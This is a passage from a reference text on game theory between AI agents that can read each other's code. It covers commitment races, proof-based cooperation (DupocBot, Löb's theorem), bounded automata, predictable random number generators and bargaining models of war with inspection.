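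Brams and Kilgour think the United States would have preferred to bomb the missiles if they had stayed. They cite Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and adviser: "If they did not remove those bases, we would remove them." With those preferences, accurate prediction leads to a compromise, because the Soviet leaders know that keeping the missiles will bring an air strike. Brams and Kilgour concede nobody can verify the two sides' rankings, but the contrast with Chicken still applies to any reader. Foresight hurts a reader in Chicken because its best reply to a hard line is to give way.

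Brams proposes to help the superior being by changing the rules so that the players can keep making moves and countermoves after their initial choices. Jordan argues that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, where each side simply chooses a strategy. The two positions can be reconciled, since Brams's solution is to play a different game. That change would help little against a program that has fixed its action and can't move again.

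### A readable agent that demands 90%

In an example made up for this reference, a reader and a readable agent can share 100 units if they agree on how to divide them. The reader makes one offer, and if the agent rejects it, both get nothing. If the agent decides only after it sees the offer, it will accept 1 unit rather than get nothing, so the reader offers 1 and keeps 99.

The agent's owner instead gives it a program that rejects any offer below 90, and the reader examines the program before making an offer. Offering 90 leaves the reader with 10, and offering less leaves it with nothing, so the reader offers 90. The owner could have demanded 99, because a reader that cares only about its own payoff would still prefer 1 to nothing.

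The owner's plan works only if the owner expects the reader to read the program, the program can't change afterwards, and the reader understands it correctly. The reader must also be free to make its best reply, with no earlier commitment of its own.

### Secret reading and deliberate ignorance

If the owner doesn't know that the reader can read the program, the owner has no reason to use the 90% rule. A proposer that can't see the rule will make the same offer with or without it, so the rule would only make the program turn down money. The owner therefore submits a program that accepts anything, and the reader secretly checks it and offers 1.

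In Chicken, a secret reader does better than it would without reading. Suppose the other driver doesn't suspect that it is being read, so it still drives on 10% of the time. The reader swerves only when the other driver is going to drive on, so it averages 0.8 instead of −0.1.

The readable side therefore has a reason to announce that it knows it is being read. If the supplier in the earlier example learned that a customer had copied its sales agent, it could install a new agent with a very high minimum price and let the customer copy that one too.

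An agent that can't hide its ability to read another agent might prefer to give up that ability. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), as recalled in Huck and Müller's *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998), the economist Thomas Schelling held that a commitment is useful only if it is irreversible and the rival reliably learns of it. Schelling also saw that the rival can interfere with the communication. A bargainer can protect himself from a threat by being unable to receive it. An AI agent might do the same by deleting its copy of the other agent, or by running on a system without access to the other agent's code.

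The reader has to give up its ability to read before the other side commits, and the other side has to know about it. A proposer that deletes its copy after the owner has installed the 90% program may offer 1 and get nothing. A promise not to look is also weak protection, because the other side has little reason to believe it. Once the other side has fixed its action, looking can only help the reader if it takes no effort.

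### Commitments that might not hold

In the commitment game, the readable agent would like to go back on its commitment once the reader has chosen Up, because it would get 3 from Left and only 2 from Right. If the reader expects this, it will play Down. The agent can then do no better than Left, and the reader gets 2 again. Doubts about whether the code will stay the same therefore help the reader here, although they hurt both sides in the trust game.

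The readable driver in Chicken needs to stay committed only until the other driver swerves, because driving on is then its best action. The 90% program needs a stronger commitment, because it has to reject an offer of 1 even though accepting would give it more. An owner who can step in and approve the offer has not committed to anything, and a reader that knows this can offer 1.

### Misreading a commitment

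A less accurate reader is harder to exploit. Brams and Kilgour consider a predictor that is right with probability p and always acts on its prediction. This reference applied their method to Chicken with Clifton's payoffs. If the readable driver drives on, the predictor swerves when its prediction is right and the two crash when it is wrong, so the readable driver averages p − 10(1 − p). If the readable driver swerves, it averages −p. Driving on is better only if p is above 5/6, or about 83%. If each driver's payoff from a crash were −100 instead of −10, p would have to be above 98%.

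A more careful reader would also consider that its reading might be wrong. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, finds that even slight noise in what the second mover observes eliminates the first-mover advantage. In the commitment game, suppose the reader is certain that the agent has fixed Right. If its reading shows Left, it assumes the reading is wrong and plays Up anyway. The agent can then switch to Left and get 3, so the reader's certainty was unfounded. If the reader is instead certain that the agent has fixed Left, it plays Down whatever it reads, and Left is the agent's best choice. The only equilibrium without randomising is therefore the original one, where the reader gets 2.

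Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that this conclusion depends on leaving out mixed equilibria, in which players randomise. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium with an outcome close to the one under perfect observation. In that equilibrium, the first mover occasionally departs from its commitment, so the second mover can no longer dismiss a surprising observation as an error.

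Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on students at Humboldt University in Berlin, using a game with the same structure as the commitment game. Without a commitment, the first mover would earn 3.20 Deutschmarks and the second mover 4.80. If the second mover could see the first mover commit, the first mover would earn 4.80 and the second mover 2.40. In the mixed equilibrium with a 10% error rate, the first mover commits 90% of the time and earns an average of 4.60 (this reference's calculation). The first mover therefore keeps most of its advantage.

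Each first mover wrote a decision on a sticker inside an envelope and drew a numbered chip from an urn of 100. The number on the chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true decision or the false one on the outside. With a 1% error rate, 13 of 20 first movers committed in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With a 10% error rate, the number who committed rose from 7 to 14 of 20, and from 3 to 9 of 11 in a separate ten-round session.

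The second movers mostly trusted the envelope. In the noisy games, they saw a signal of commitment 212 times and refused to go along with it only 16 times. The first movers learned to rely on this trust. These were small groups of students, and an AI reader might weigh the chance of an error more carefully. But the mixed equilibrium doesn't depend on careless readers, so better reasoning alone wouldn't necessarily protect the reader.

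Researchers have also reached different conclusions about games in which observing lowers the observer's payoff. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, find that in many standard games a small reduction gives the same equilibrium payoffs as if nobody could observe the leader. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, studies contests in which the second mover gives up some payoff for a signal whose precision it chooses, and finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment. Both outcomes are possible in the commitment game when a look lowers the reader's payoff by 0.1. In one equilibrium the reader never looks and gets 2, and in another it looks half the time and averages 0.95.

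### A reader that commits before it looks

The reader loses in these games because everyone knows that it will make its best reply. It could do better by binding itself to a different rule before the other side chooses a program. Suppose it publicly commits to offer 50 to any program that will accept 50, and nothing to any program that demands more. The owner of the readable agent would then get nothing with the 90% program and 50 with one that accepts 50, so it would choose the second. In the commitment game, a reader bound to play Down whatever it finds would get 2 again. The commitment would have to be binding, because playing Down against Right would give the reader 0 instead of 1.

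The owner has to learn of the reader's rule while it can still change its agent's program. If the 90% program can no longer change, a reader that punishes it gives up the 10 units it could have had. The reader also has trouble proving that it will punish, just as it couldn't prove in the Prisoner's Dilemma that it would cooperate. The readable agent can let the reader inspect its code, but the reader would need other evidence, such as a contract with a penalty or a deposit held by a third party.

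### The race to commit

If both sides can commit, each wants to commit first. Clifton, following Daniel Kokotajlo, calls this a commitment race and compares it to two drivers in Chicken hurrying to throw out their steering wheels where the other can see. The owner of a readable agent wants the 90% program in place before the reader announces a rule, and the reader wants to announce its rule first.

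Two agents that commit without knowing what the other has done may fail to reach a deal. Suppose, in an example made up for this reference, that two agents are dividing 100 units and each can either demand 90 or be flexible. Two flexible agents get 50 each, a flexible agent gets 10 against one that demands 90, and two agents that both demand 90 get nothing. If they choose at the same time, there is an equilibrium in which each demands 90 with probability 80%. They then fail to agree 64% of the time and average only 18 each. If one agent could read the other's demand of 90 before choosing, it would give way and take 10. This is less than the 18 it would average if they chose at the same time, but they would always reach a deal.

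Clifton points out that transparency can either hinder or encourage commitment. A country that monitors another closely may discover an attempt to build a doomsday device before it is finished. But a driver playing chicken has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it. With one-sided inspection, the reader can see the readable agent's progress toward a commitment, while the readable agent can see only what the reader chooses to make public.

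Clifton argues in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that better ways of proving commitments won't remove the problem, because agents will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. Conditional commitments could reduce the damage. Each agent might add a rule to try a second bargaining procedure if their demands turn out to be incompatible, and perhaps a third if that fails. The reader could check that the readable agent's program contains such a rule, but the readable agent would have to trust that the reader's program does too.

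## When both can read but one can analyse more

If two agents can read each other's code, neither has to take the other's rules on trust, but either may still be unable to work out what the other will do. An agent with more computing power may then be able to predict its opponent's action while the opponent cannot predict what the agent will do.

### DupocBot and proof budgets

DupocBot(k), short for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation", is a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. It reads its opponent's code and searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that the opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The number k is its proof budget.

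If the opponent's entire code is an instruction to cooperate, a DupocBot with a large enough budget finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate and does the same, so both get 2. If the code is an instruction to defect, DupocBot defects whatever its budget, because no proof of cooperation exists.

The outcome is harder to predict when DupocBot meets a copy of itself, because each program cooperates only if it first proves that the other will. If k is large enough, both find a proof and cooperate. When Critch and colleagues put this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% expected both searches to run out and both programs to defect.

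### How Löb's theorem resolves the circle

In 1955, the logician Martin Löb proved that if a proof system can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true", it can also prove X itself. Here, X is the statement that both DupocBots cooperate. Anyone who reads the code can verify that if X has a proof of at most k symbols, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes X true.

The rest of the argument, which Critch and colleagues summarise in words, uses a sentence that refers to itself.

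1. Write a sentence S that means "if S has a short proof, the two programs cooperate". Logicians have a standard method for building such sentences.
2. Suppose S has a short proof. The proof system can check that proof and so establish that S has a short proof. Combining this with S gives a proof that the programs cooperate.
3. The programs find that proof, so they cooperate. We have now shown that if S has a short proof, the programs cooperate.
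4. But that is what S claims, so we have proved S.
5. Our proof of S is itself short, so by step 3 the programs cooperate.

"Short" here means short enough to fit within the budget. The proof is much the same for every k, except that it includes the number k itself, and a number with a hundred digits takes only about a hundred symbols to write. The proof therefore grows much more slowly than the budget, and above some threshold it fits. The theorem establishes that this threshold exists but doesn't give its value.

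Duclaux and colleagues have since checked the result in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. They also removed an assumption about how efficiently a proof system can check its own proofs. They proved what the programs' searches would find instead of running the searches, because finding a proof by trying every string of symbols in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the proof's length. Critch and colleagues point out that the search order makes no difference to the theorem. Two DupocBots that tried the proof of their own cooperation first would finish in a fraction of a second. A weak agent may therefore lack the right proof more than it lacks computing power, and a stronger agent could supply that proof.

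### What happens when the budgets differ

Critch and colleagues prove that two DupocBots cooperate when they have the same budget. Critch (2016) gives the result for unequal budgets in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, which appeared in a journal in 2019 under another title. He considers programs that search for proofs of up to k + G(ℓ) symbols, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code and G is an increasing function. A program is "G-fair" if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof, within that limit, that its opponent cooperates.

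Critch proves that for any two G-fair programs A and B there is a threshold r such that A with budget m and B with budget n cooperate whenever m and n are both above r. The programs don't have to share code or even a programming language. G has to grow fast enough, but with an efficient proof system it only needs to grow slightly faster than in proportion to the length of the opponent's code.

The theorem puts no limit on the gap between the budgets, as long as the weaker program has enough power to follow the proof. If r were a million, a program with a budget of two million would cooperate with one whose budget was a trillion times larger.

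The extra allowance G(ℓ) is needed because the weaker program's proof has to mention its opponent, and the opponent's code includes its budget. Suppose a plain DupocBot with a budget of 1,000 symbols meets one whose budget takes 2,000 digits to write out (this reference's own example). The weaker program can't state the claim it needs to prove, so it defects. The stronger program therefore can't prove that its opponent will cooperate, so it defects too.

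For less extreme gaps, plain DupocBots don't need the allowance. The same bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that DupocBots with budgets of k and 1,000k will cooperate if k is large enough. (This extension is also this reference's own.)

When two such programs cooperate, the designer of the stronger one can't gain by switching to another program. DupocBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, so no program can earn more than 2 against it.

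### Why a weak DupocBot can't be exploited

A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true. If DupocBot uses a sound system and cooperates, it has found a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so the opponent does cooperate. DupocBot therefore never gets −1, the payoff for cooperating with a defector.

This protection holds for every budget and opponent. A DupocBot with a budget of ten symbols finds no proofs, so it always defects and gets at least 0. A far stronger opponent may know exactly what DupocBot will do, but it cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement, however much computing power it has.

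A weak DupocBot misses out on cooperation that it can't verify. Suppose a stronger agent would cooperate with anyone who cooperated with it, but its code is too complicated for DupocBot to analyse. DupocBot defects, the stronger agent predicts this and defects too, and both get 0 instead of 2. The stronger agent's designer therefore has a reason to write code that a weaker program can analyse.

CupodBot(k), the mirror image of DupocBot, cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when the two programs meet with equal budgets of any size, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns DupocBot into CupodBot and turns any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot must be the one that defects, because it cooperates only when it can prove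 that its opponent will cooperate.

DupocBot's protection depends on the game as well as the proof system, because it needs a default action that guarantees an acceptable payoff whatever the opponent does. Critch and colleagues describe a larger version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a third action, encroachment, which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. A player that defects against an encroacher gets −1, while a player that encroaches gets at least 0. A DupocBot that defaulted to defection could therefore get −1 whenever its proof search failed, so it would need to default to encroachment.

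Chicken has no similarly good default. With the payoffs used earlier, a program that finds no proof can drive on and risk −10, or swerve and risk only −1. But if it swerves, a stronger opponent that predicts this will drive on and get 1.

The statement that DupocBot proves must also cover all the harm the opponent could do. If the sales agent proves that the purchasing agent will pay the agreed price, the purchasing agent could still send the string that crashes the sales agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "the opponent cooperates" covers everything only because the payoff table contains no actions besides cooperating and defecting.

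The code must also belong to the program that will run. Duclaux and colleagues note that an opponent can exploit DupocBot under partial transparency, because the opponent may not be one of the programs that DupocBot expected to cooperate. Proofs about random behaviour also give less protection. Critch and colleagues consider a DupocBot that cooperates 90% of the time if it can prove that its opponent cooperates at least 90% of the time. With large budgets, two copies both cooperate at least 80% of the time, but each can still cooperate while the other defects in up to 10% of games.

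### Why it can be expensive to prove that a search failed

DupocBot defects because its search found no proof. To predict this, another program has to prove that no short proof exists, which can take a longer proof than any the search considered.

Duclaux and colleagues demonstrate this with a program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect against a copy of itself. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The search fails, because if AntiBot found a proof it would cooperate, and the system would have proved something false. AntiBot therefore defects.

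For at least some failed searches with budget k, any proof of what the program did as a result is longer than k symbols. Suppose instead that there were always a proof of at most k symbols. For AntiBot, this would be a proof that it defects. But AntiBot was searching for exactly that proof within that length, so its search would not have failed.

Checking every candidate is always enough to prove that a search failed, but such a proof could be enormously long, and nobody knows how much shorter it could be. Duclaux and colleagues connect this question to the open problem in logic of how long a proof a system needs to show that it can't derive a contradiction in n symbols or fewer. The length must grow at least as fast as some small power of n, but logicians don't know whether about n symbols would be enough.

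The outcome of some simple encounters depends on whether one program can prove that another's search for a proof will fail. PrudentBot cooperates only if it proves that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against an unconditional defector. The second condition stops it from cooperating with programs that cooperate with everyone. DupocBot meets that condition, but only because it searches for a proof that the defector will cooperate and doesn't find one. The two programs cooperate if PrudentBot can prove within its budget that this search fails, and otherwise both defect. Nine of the 78 pairings among the twelve programs that Duclaux and colleagues studied depend on questions of this kind.

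A stronger agent has an advantage because it may have the budget to prove that a weaker agent's search will fail, while the weaker agent can't do the same. How much this matters depends on the weaker agent's default action. If the stronger agent can prove that a weak CupodBot will run out of budget, it knows that CupodBot will cooperate, so it can defect and get a payoff of 3. If the weaker agent is a DupocBot, the stronger agent learns only that DupocBot will defect.

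Giving one agent more analytical power may not restore cooperation, however. Suppose PrudentBot had a budget large enough to certify that DupocBot's search failed. DupocBot would still have to prove, within its own smaller budget, that PrudentBot would cooperate, and that proof may depend on the same fact, which takes a large budget to establish.

### Unequal memory in repeated games

In repeated games, an agent can also learn about its opponent by playing against it. Economists have used finite automata to model games in which one player has much less memory than the other. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states. Each state specifies an action, and the opponent's move determines the next state. An automaton that cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move needs only two states.

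Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded versus Unbounded Rationality*, consider a game between a finite automaton and an opponent with no limits, where both care about their long-run average payoff. They require that the opponent can always steer the automaton from any state to any other, so no experiment does lasting damage. The opponent then has a single strategy that is best against every such automaton, learning how it works and then playing the best response. The automaton's designer can exploit this by choosing one against which the best response favours the automaton.

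The automaton below is this reference's own example, for the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs. It starts in state 1.

| State | Automaton's action | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defect | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | cooperate | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | defect | 1 | 3 |

If the stronger player always cooperates, it gets −1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, an average of 0.5. If it defects in state 2, it gets 3 once, but it then has to cooperate against defections in states 3 and 1 before it can get 3 again, so its average is 1/3. If it always defects, it gets 0. Its best response is therefore to cooperate every time, which gives the three-state automaton an average of 2.5. The stronger player has the same problem as the reader facing the program that demanded 90%, except that it discovered the demand by playing instead of reading.

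The weak player has no such advantage in a zero-sum game. Gilboa and Samet show that the unlimited player can push any finite automaton's long-run payoff down to the minimum the automaton could have guaranteed itself.

Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, asks how much larger an automaton must be to exploit a smaller one in a zero-sum game. Neither side sees which automaton the other has chosen, and both can choose at random. He finds that the larger automaton gains almost nothing in the long run unless its number of states grows exponentially with its opponent's. If that number grows fast enough, the larger automaton can eventually do as well as if its opponent had to announce every move in advance.

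In another of this reference's own examples, a weak player in a heads-or-tails guessing game tosses a coin 20 times, stores the results and plays them in a loop, which takes 20 states. An opponent that wants to record the whole loop needs a different state for each of the 2²⁰ sequences it might see, more than a million. If it could read the loop before choosing its own automaton, it would need only 20 states to predict every move, so reading can replace a large amount of memory.

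The exponential gap is also less protective than it sounds, because a computer with 20 bits of memory already has more than a million states. For programs on ordinary hardware, an opponent needs only about as many bits of memory as the loop has moves, and enough rounds to observe the loop.

### Predictable random numbers

Most programs that make random choices use a pseudorandom number generator, which calculates a sequence of numbers from a starting value called a seed. The sequence looks random, but anyone who knows the method and the seed can calculate it too.

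In another example made up for this reference, a weak agent starts with a seed, a whole number from 0 to 15. Each round, it plays heads if its current number is 8 or more and tails otherwise. It then multiplies the number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. A reader that knows this rule but not the seed can test all 16 seeds against the moves it sees. After at most five rounds, only one seed fits, and the reader can predict every later move.

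Real generators have far more possible seeds, and cryptographers design the best ones so that no practical amount of computing will reveal the next number from the earlier ones. But if an agent uses a poor generator, a stronger opponent may be able to predict it completely even when an equally capable one can't. Even the best generator offers no protection if the code the reader receives includes the seed.

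A reader's computing power can determine whether it predicts only the odds of another agent's action or the action itself. When the stronger agent can predict the action, the weaker agent is worse off in rock-paper-scissors, but both sides benefit in the trust game. An agent that wants others to trust it may therefore prefer a random number generator they can predict.

### Does unequal computing power lead to defection?

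A commenter in an online discussion of program games predicted that cooperation would easily give way to defection if one side had more computing time, better access to the other's code, or some chance of faking its own code. The theory supports part of this prediction.

Extra computing time for one side doesn't by itself end cooperation between G-fair programs, provided the weaker one is above the threshold. Below the threshold, the weaker program can't verify anything, and if it is a DupocBot, both sides defect. Giving both sides more computing time can also cause defection. Two CupodBots with tiny budgets cooperate because neither finds any proof, but Critch and colleagues show that with large budgets they defect against each other, because Löb's theorem makes the prediction of defection self-fulfilling.

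The commenter's other two conditions, one-sided access and fake code, are more damaging. One-sided access leaves mutual defection as the only equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, unless the reader can commit publicly. Fake code makes DupocBot's proofs worthless, because they describe a program that isn't playing. The commenter's prediction is therefore more convincing about access and deception than about computing power. However, two real agents with very different abilities might well fall below a threshold that nobody has calculated.

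### Asymmetric understanding in markets

Two DupocBots with different budgets at least use the same language. The one with the larger budget can find longer proofs, but the other would understand each line. Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier describes a deeper inequality in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the August 2026 Jackson Hole central banking symposium. He argues that AI agents may learn to anticipate how people respond while people systematically misread the agents, which he calls asymmetric understanding.

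He distinguishes it from asymmetric information, where two parties know different facts but describe the world in the same terms. Two bond traders may disagree about whether interest rates will rise or fall next, but each knows what the other means by a rise. A neural network's decision rule may not translate into terms a person could use. Engineers can record everything that happens inside the network and still be unable to explain in those terms why it made a complex decision.

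Brunnermeier's main example is a 2016 game of Go in which the program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Commentators at first thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a mistake, and only later saw how strong it was. Once they had worked out its logic, the asymmetry disappeared for that move. An unexplained mechanism isn't enough to create the problem. Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before scientists explained how it worked, but aspirin doesn't adapt to the people who study it.

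In financial markets, people use prices to infer what other traders know, which requires some idea of how those traders turn information into orders. Brunnermeier argues that if AI agents place many of the orders and nobody can interpret their rules, prices will become harder to read, even though the traders may have more information. Less sophisticated traders might then leave or move to venues that exclude AI agents, and those who remained would find it harder to buy and sell. Two AI traders that couldn't understand each other would add to the confusion, but Brunnermeier wouldn't call their relationship asymmetric, because neither has the advantage.

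Brunnermeier also expects central banks to be at a disadvantage when they communicate with markets. A central bank sometimes keeps its intentions vague so that traders can't exploit them. An AI agent that can predict how officials think may see through the vagueness, much as the reader saw through the weak generator. He concludes that only genuine randomisation would remain robust, and recommends simpler rules for central banks and separate markets where people could keep trading without AI.

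The weaker side can plan for the worst, as DupocBot does by defecting unless it finds a proof. Brunnermeier sees some promise in this approach but notes that a planner must first specify the range of things that might go wrong, which may be impossible with an agent nobody understands. He calls his policy ideas speculative and the scenario extreme, and he thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks. He argues about what could happen and does not measure how well AI traders now predict people or how badly people misread them. People also keep some advantages, including local and private knowledge that an AI agent's training data may not contain.

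## When information leads to settlement and when it leads to attack

An agent that wants something from another agent can bargain for it or try to take it, for example through a lawsuit, a price war or a cyberattack. Political scientists have studied this choice most closely in wars between countries. In their basic model, each side compares what it expects from fighting with what it expects from a deal, and two AI agents could make the same comparison. (Unless a source is named, the numbers in this section and the results derived from them are this reference's own.)

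### The bargaining model of war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why two rational countries would ever fight, since a war leaves them with less to share. He imagines two people who can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. They can also fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

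More generally, suppose A and B dispute something worth 1. A wins a war with probability p, and the war costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B. Fighting is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. If a deal gives A a share x, both sides prefer it to war when

p − c_A < x < p + c_B

These values of x are the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, the combined costs of war, so some deal is better for both sides whenever fighting costs anything. (A side that values harm to the other counts part of the other's costs as a gain, which makes the range narrower.)

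Fearon assumes that the two sides can divide the prize as finely as they like and that neither enjoys gambling. The first assumption matters less than it seems, because, as Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem*, two countries could allocate an indivisible territory by a lottery with the same odds as a war, and both would save the costs of fighting. But the loser of the lottery has no reason to hand over the territory.

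If a better deal always exists, something must prevent the two sides from finding or keeping it. Fearon gives two main explanations. One is private information that a side has reason to hide or exaggerate. The other is a commitment problem, where at least one side would break the deal later and both know it.

Private information can keep two sides from finding the bargaining range. If both people in the $100 example are sure they would win, each values the fight at $80, and no split satisfies both. They could correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but a side that wants a better deal will claim to be strong whether or not it is. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The warnings had little effect because German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to give them even if it was bluffing.

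An agent that can read the other side's program can find out how strong that side is or what it would accept, without relying on its claims. If uncertainty about these facts were the only obstacle to a deal, reading the program would remove it.

### An inspection that reveals two things

Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, and they refused to make any real concessions over Korea or Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at about 50% if it attacked at once. According to Fearon, Japan might have got a compromise by convincing the Russians that they were overconfident. But the Russians would not have believed a mere announcement, and explaining convincingly how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

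DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example of this difficulty in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. One country, the reader, offers to split a territory with another, the readable country. If the readable country refuses, they go to war. The reader doesn't know whether the readable country's army is strong or weak, or which of two places is that country's weak point. It can launch a sneak attack on either place whether or not there is a war, but attacking the wrong one would lose it more than attacking the right one would gain. Because it has no idea which place is the weak point, it attacks neither. If the readable country lets inspectors in to assess its army, they will also find the weak point.

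Suppose a strong country would win a war with probability 0.6 and a weak one with probability 0.3. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the country is strong. A strong country would get 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, so it accepts any offer of at least 0.5. A weak country would get 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so it accepts any offer of at least 0.2.

The reader could offer 0.5, which both types accept, and keep 0.5 for itself. If it offers 0.2 instead, there is an 80% chance that the country is weak and accepts, leaving the reader with 0.8, and a 20% chance that the country is strong and fights, leaving the reader with 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The average is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, so the reader offers 0.2 and goes to war whenever the country is strong. It would offer 0.5 only if it thought the country was more than 60% likely to be strong.

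The reader acts rationally in accepting a 20% risk of war, because the low offer is so much more profitable when it works. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether war breaks out in a particular case is partly a matter of chance. This is true in the example, where the same uncertainty and offer lead to war one time in five and to a settlement otherwise.

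### When a strong country would open itself

If a strong country could prove its strength, the reader would offer 0.5, and the two sides would avoid a war and its combined loss of 0.2. But the inspectors would also find the country's weak point. Suppose the reader gains 0.05 and the readable country loses 0.08 from a sneak attack there, while the reader would lose 0.10 by attacking the wrong place.

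A strong country stays closed, even though opening would raise the two sides' combined payoff from 0.80 to 0.97. If it opens, it gets an offer of 0.5, accepts it and then suffers the sneak attack, so it ends up with 0.42. If it stays closed, it gets an offer of 0.2, goes to war and ends up with 0.5 on average.

The reason is that the reader makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer (an ultimatum), so it keeps everything saved by avoiding war. Suppose instead that a country which has proved its strength gets a share s of the saved costs. If it would otherwise have had to fight, it should open itself when

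s × (combined costs of war) > damage from exposure

Here the combined costs are 0.2 and the damage is 0.08, so the strong country opens only if s is above 40%. If the two sides split the savings equally, it gets 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.08 = 0.52 by opening, so it opens. In an ultimatum s is zero, so any damage makes it refuse.

The reader would like to promise a better offer. If it gave 0.6 to every country that opened itself to inspection and proved strong, it would keep 0.4 and gain 0.05 from the sneak attack, which is better than the 0.3 it expects from war. But once the inspectors have reported, the reader does best by offering only 0.5. This promise, like a promise not to use the weak point, works only if the reader can bind itself before the inspection.

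Economists have found that in many settings, private information comes out as long as its holders can prove it. Those with the best news reveal it, everyone assumes that those who stay silent have worse news, the best of these then reveal theirs, and so on. Economists call this unravelling. It would happen in the example if inspectors could assess the army without finding the weak point and a strong country got even a tiny share of the savings. Strong countries would accept inspection, and the reader would know that any country that refused was weak. But if the inspectors find the weak point too, both strong and weak countries refuse, since a weak country would get only 0.12 by accepting instead of 0.2 by refusing, and the reader learns nothing from a refusal.

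### Reading without consent

An AI agent's owner may have no chance to refuse inspection, as when the customer copied the supplier's sales agent without asking permission. The next table compares three situations in the war example, with the reader's payoff averaged over strong and weak countries.

| What the reader learns | Reader | Strong country | Weak country | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | if the country is strong |
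| Strength only | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.20 | never |
| Strength and weak point | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.12 | never, but always a sneak attack |

When the reader learns only the readable country's strength, it can always make the smallest offer that country will accept. War no longer occurs, and the reader keeps the whole saving from avoiding it, which averages 0.04. The readable country is no better or worse off.

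When the reader also learns the weak point, war still disappears, but the readable country loses 0.08 to a sneak attack whether it is strong or weak. The combined payoff is 0.97, slightly higher than the 0.96 with no reading, because the sneak attacks destroy less than the wars would have. If the readable country lost 0.10 to each attack instead, the combined payoff would fall to 0.95. An outsider who counted only wars would see an improvement in both cases.

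The reader's knowledge of a country's strength can also hurt that country without leading to an attack. Suppose that, without reading, the reader would think there was a 70% chance that the other country was strong. It would offer 0.5 whether the country was strong or weak, which would give a weak country 0.3 more than it could get by fighting. If the reader learns that the country is weak, it keeps that 0.3 for itself. There would have been no war without reading, so reading only moves territory from the weak country to the reader.

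### When the reader strikes first

So far the sneak attack has been a small addition to a settlement. A more serious weakness could change who would win the war. The inspecting agent may then prefer to fight even when it knows everything about its opponent.

For example, suppose the reader would normally beat a strong country with probability 0.4, but discovers a flaw that raises its chance to 0.7 if it attacks today. The country will repair the flaw tomorrow. An attack today is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the reader. After the repair, the country could get 0.5 by fighting, so it will never leave the reader more than 0.5. The reader attacks because even the most generous peace the country would keep to is worth less.

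In general, let the flaw raise the reader's chance of winning from q to q + Δ, and let the costs of war be c_R for the reader and c_T for the other side. An attack is worth q + Δ − c_R now, and the best lasting peace is worth q + c_T. The reader prefers to strike if

Δ > c_R + c_T

The flaw rules out a lasting peace only if it raises the reader's chance of winning by more than the combined costs of war. In the example, the flaw raises that chance by 0.3, and the combined costs are 0.2. If the flaw raised it by only 0.1, an attack would be worth 0.4 and the two sides could still agree on a lasting peace.

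Both sides would do better with a permanent split of 0.7 for the reader and 0.3 for the readable country than with this war, which leaves the readable country with 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. But they can't enforce that split, and the country would demand more after the repair. This is a commitment problem, and more information about either side's strength or intentions wouldn't solve it.

The result depends on what the country can hand over before the repair. If it could irrevocably transfer 0.7 of the territory today, the reader would take it and go home. Suppose that it can transfer only a fraction w of everything at stake, and that the two sides divide the rest after the repair, when the costs of a fight will have shrunk in proportion to what is left. The reader then strikes only if

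Δ > c_R + c_T + w(1 − q − c_T)

With these numbers, the right-hand side is 0.2 + 0.5w. If the country can transfer more than a fifth of the total at once, the reader prefers to settle.

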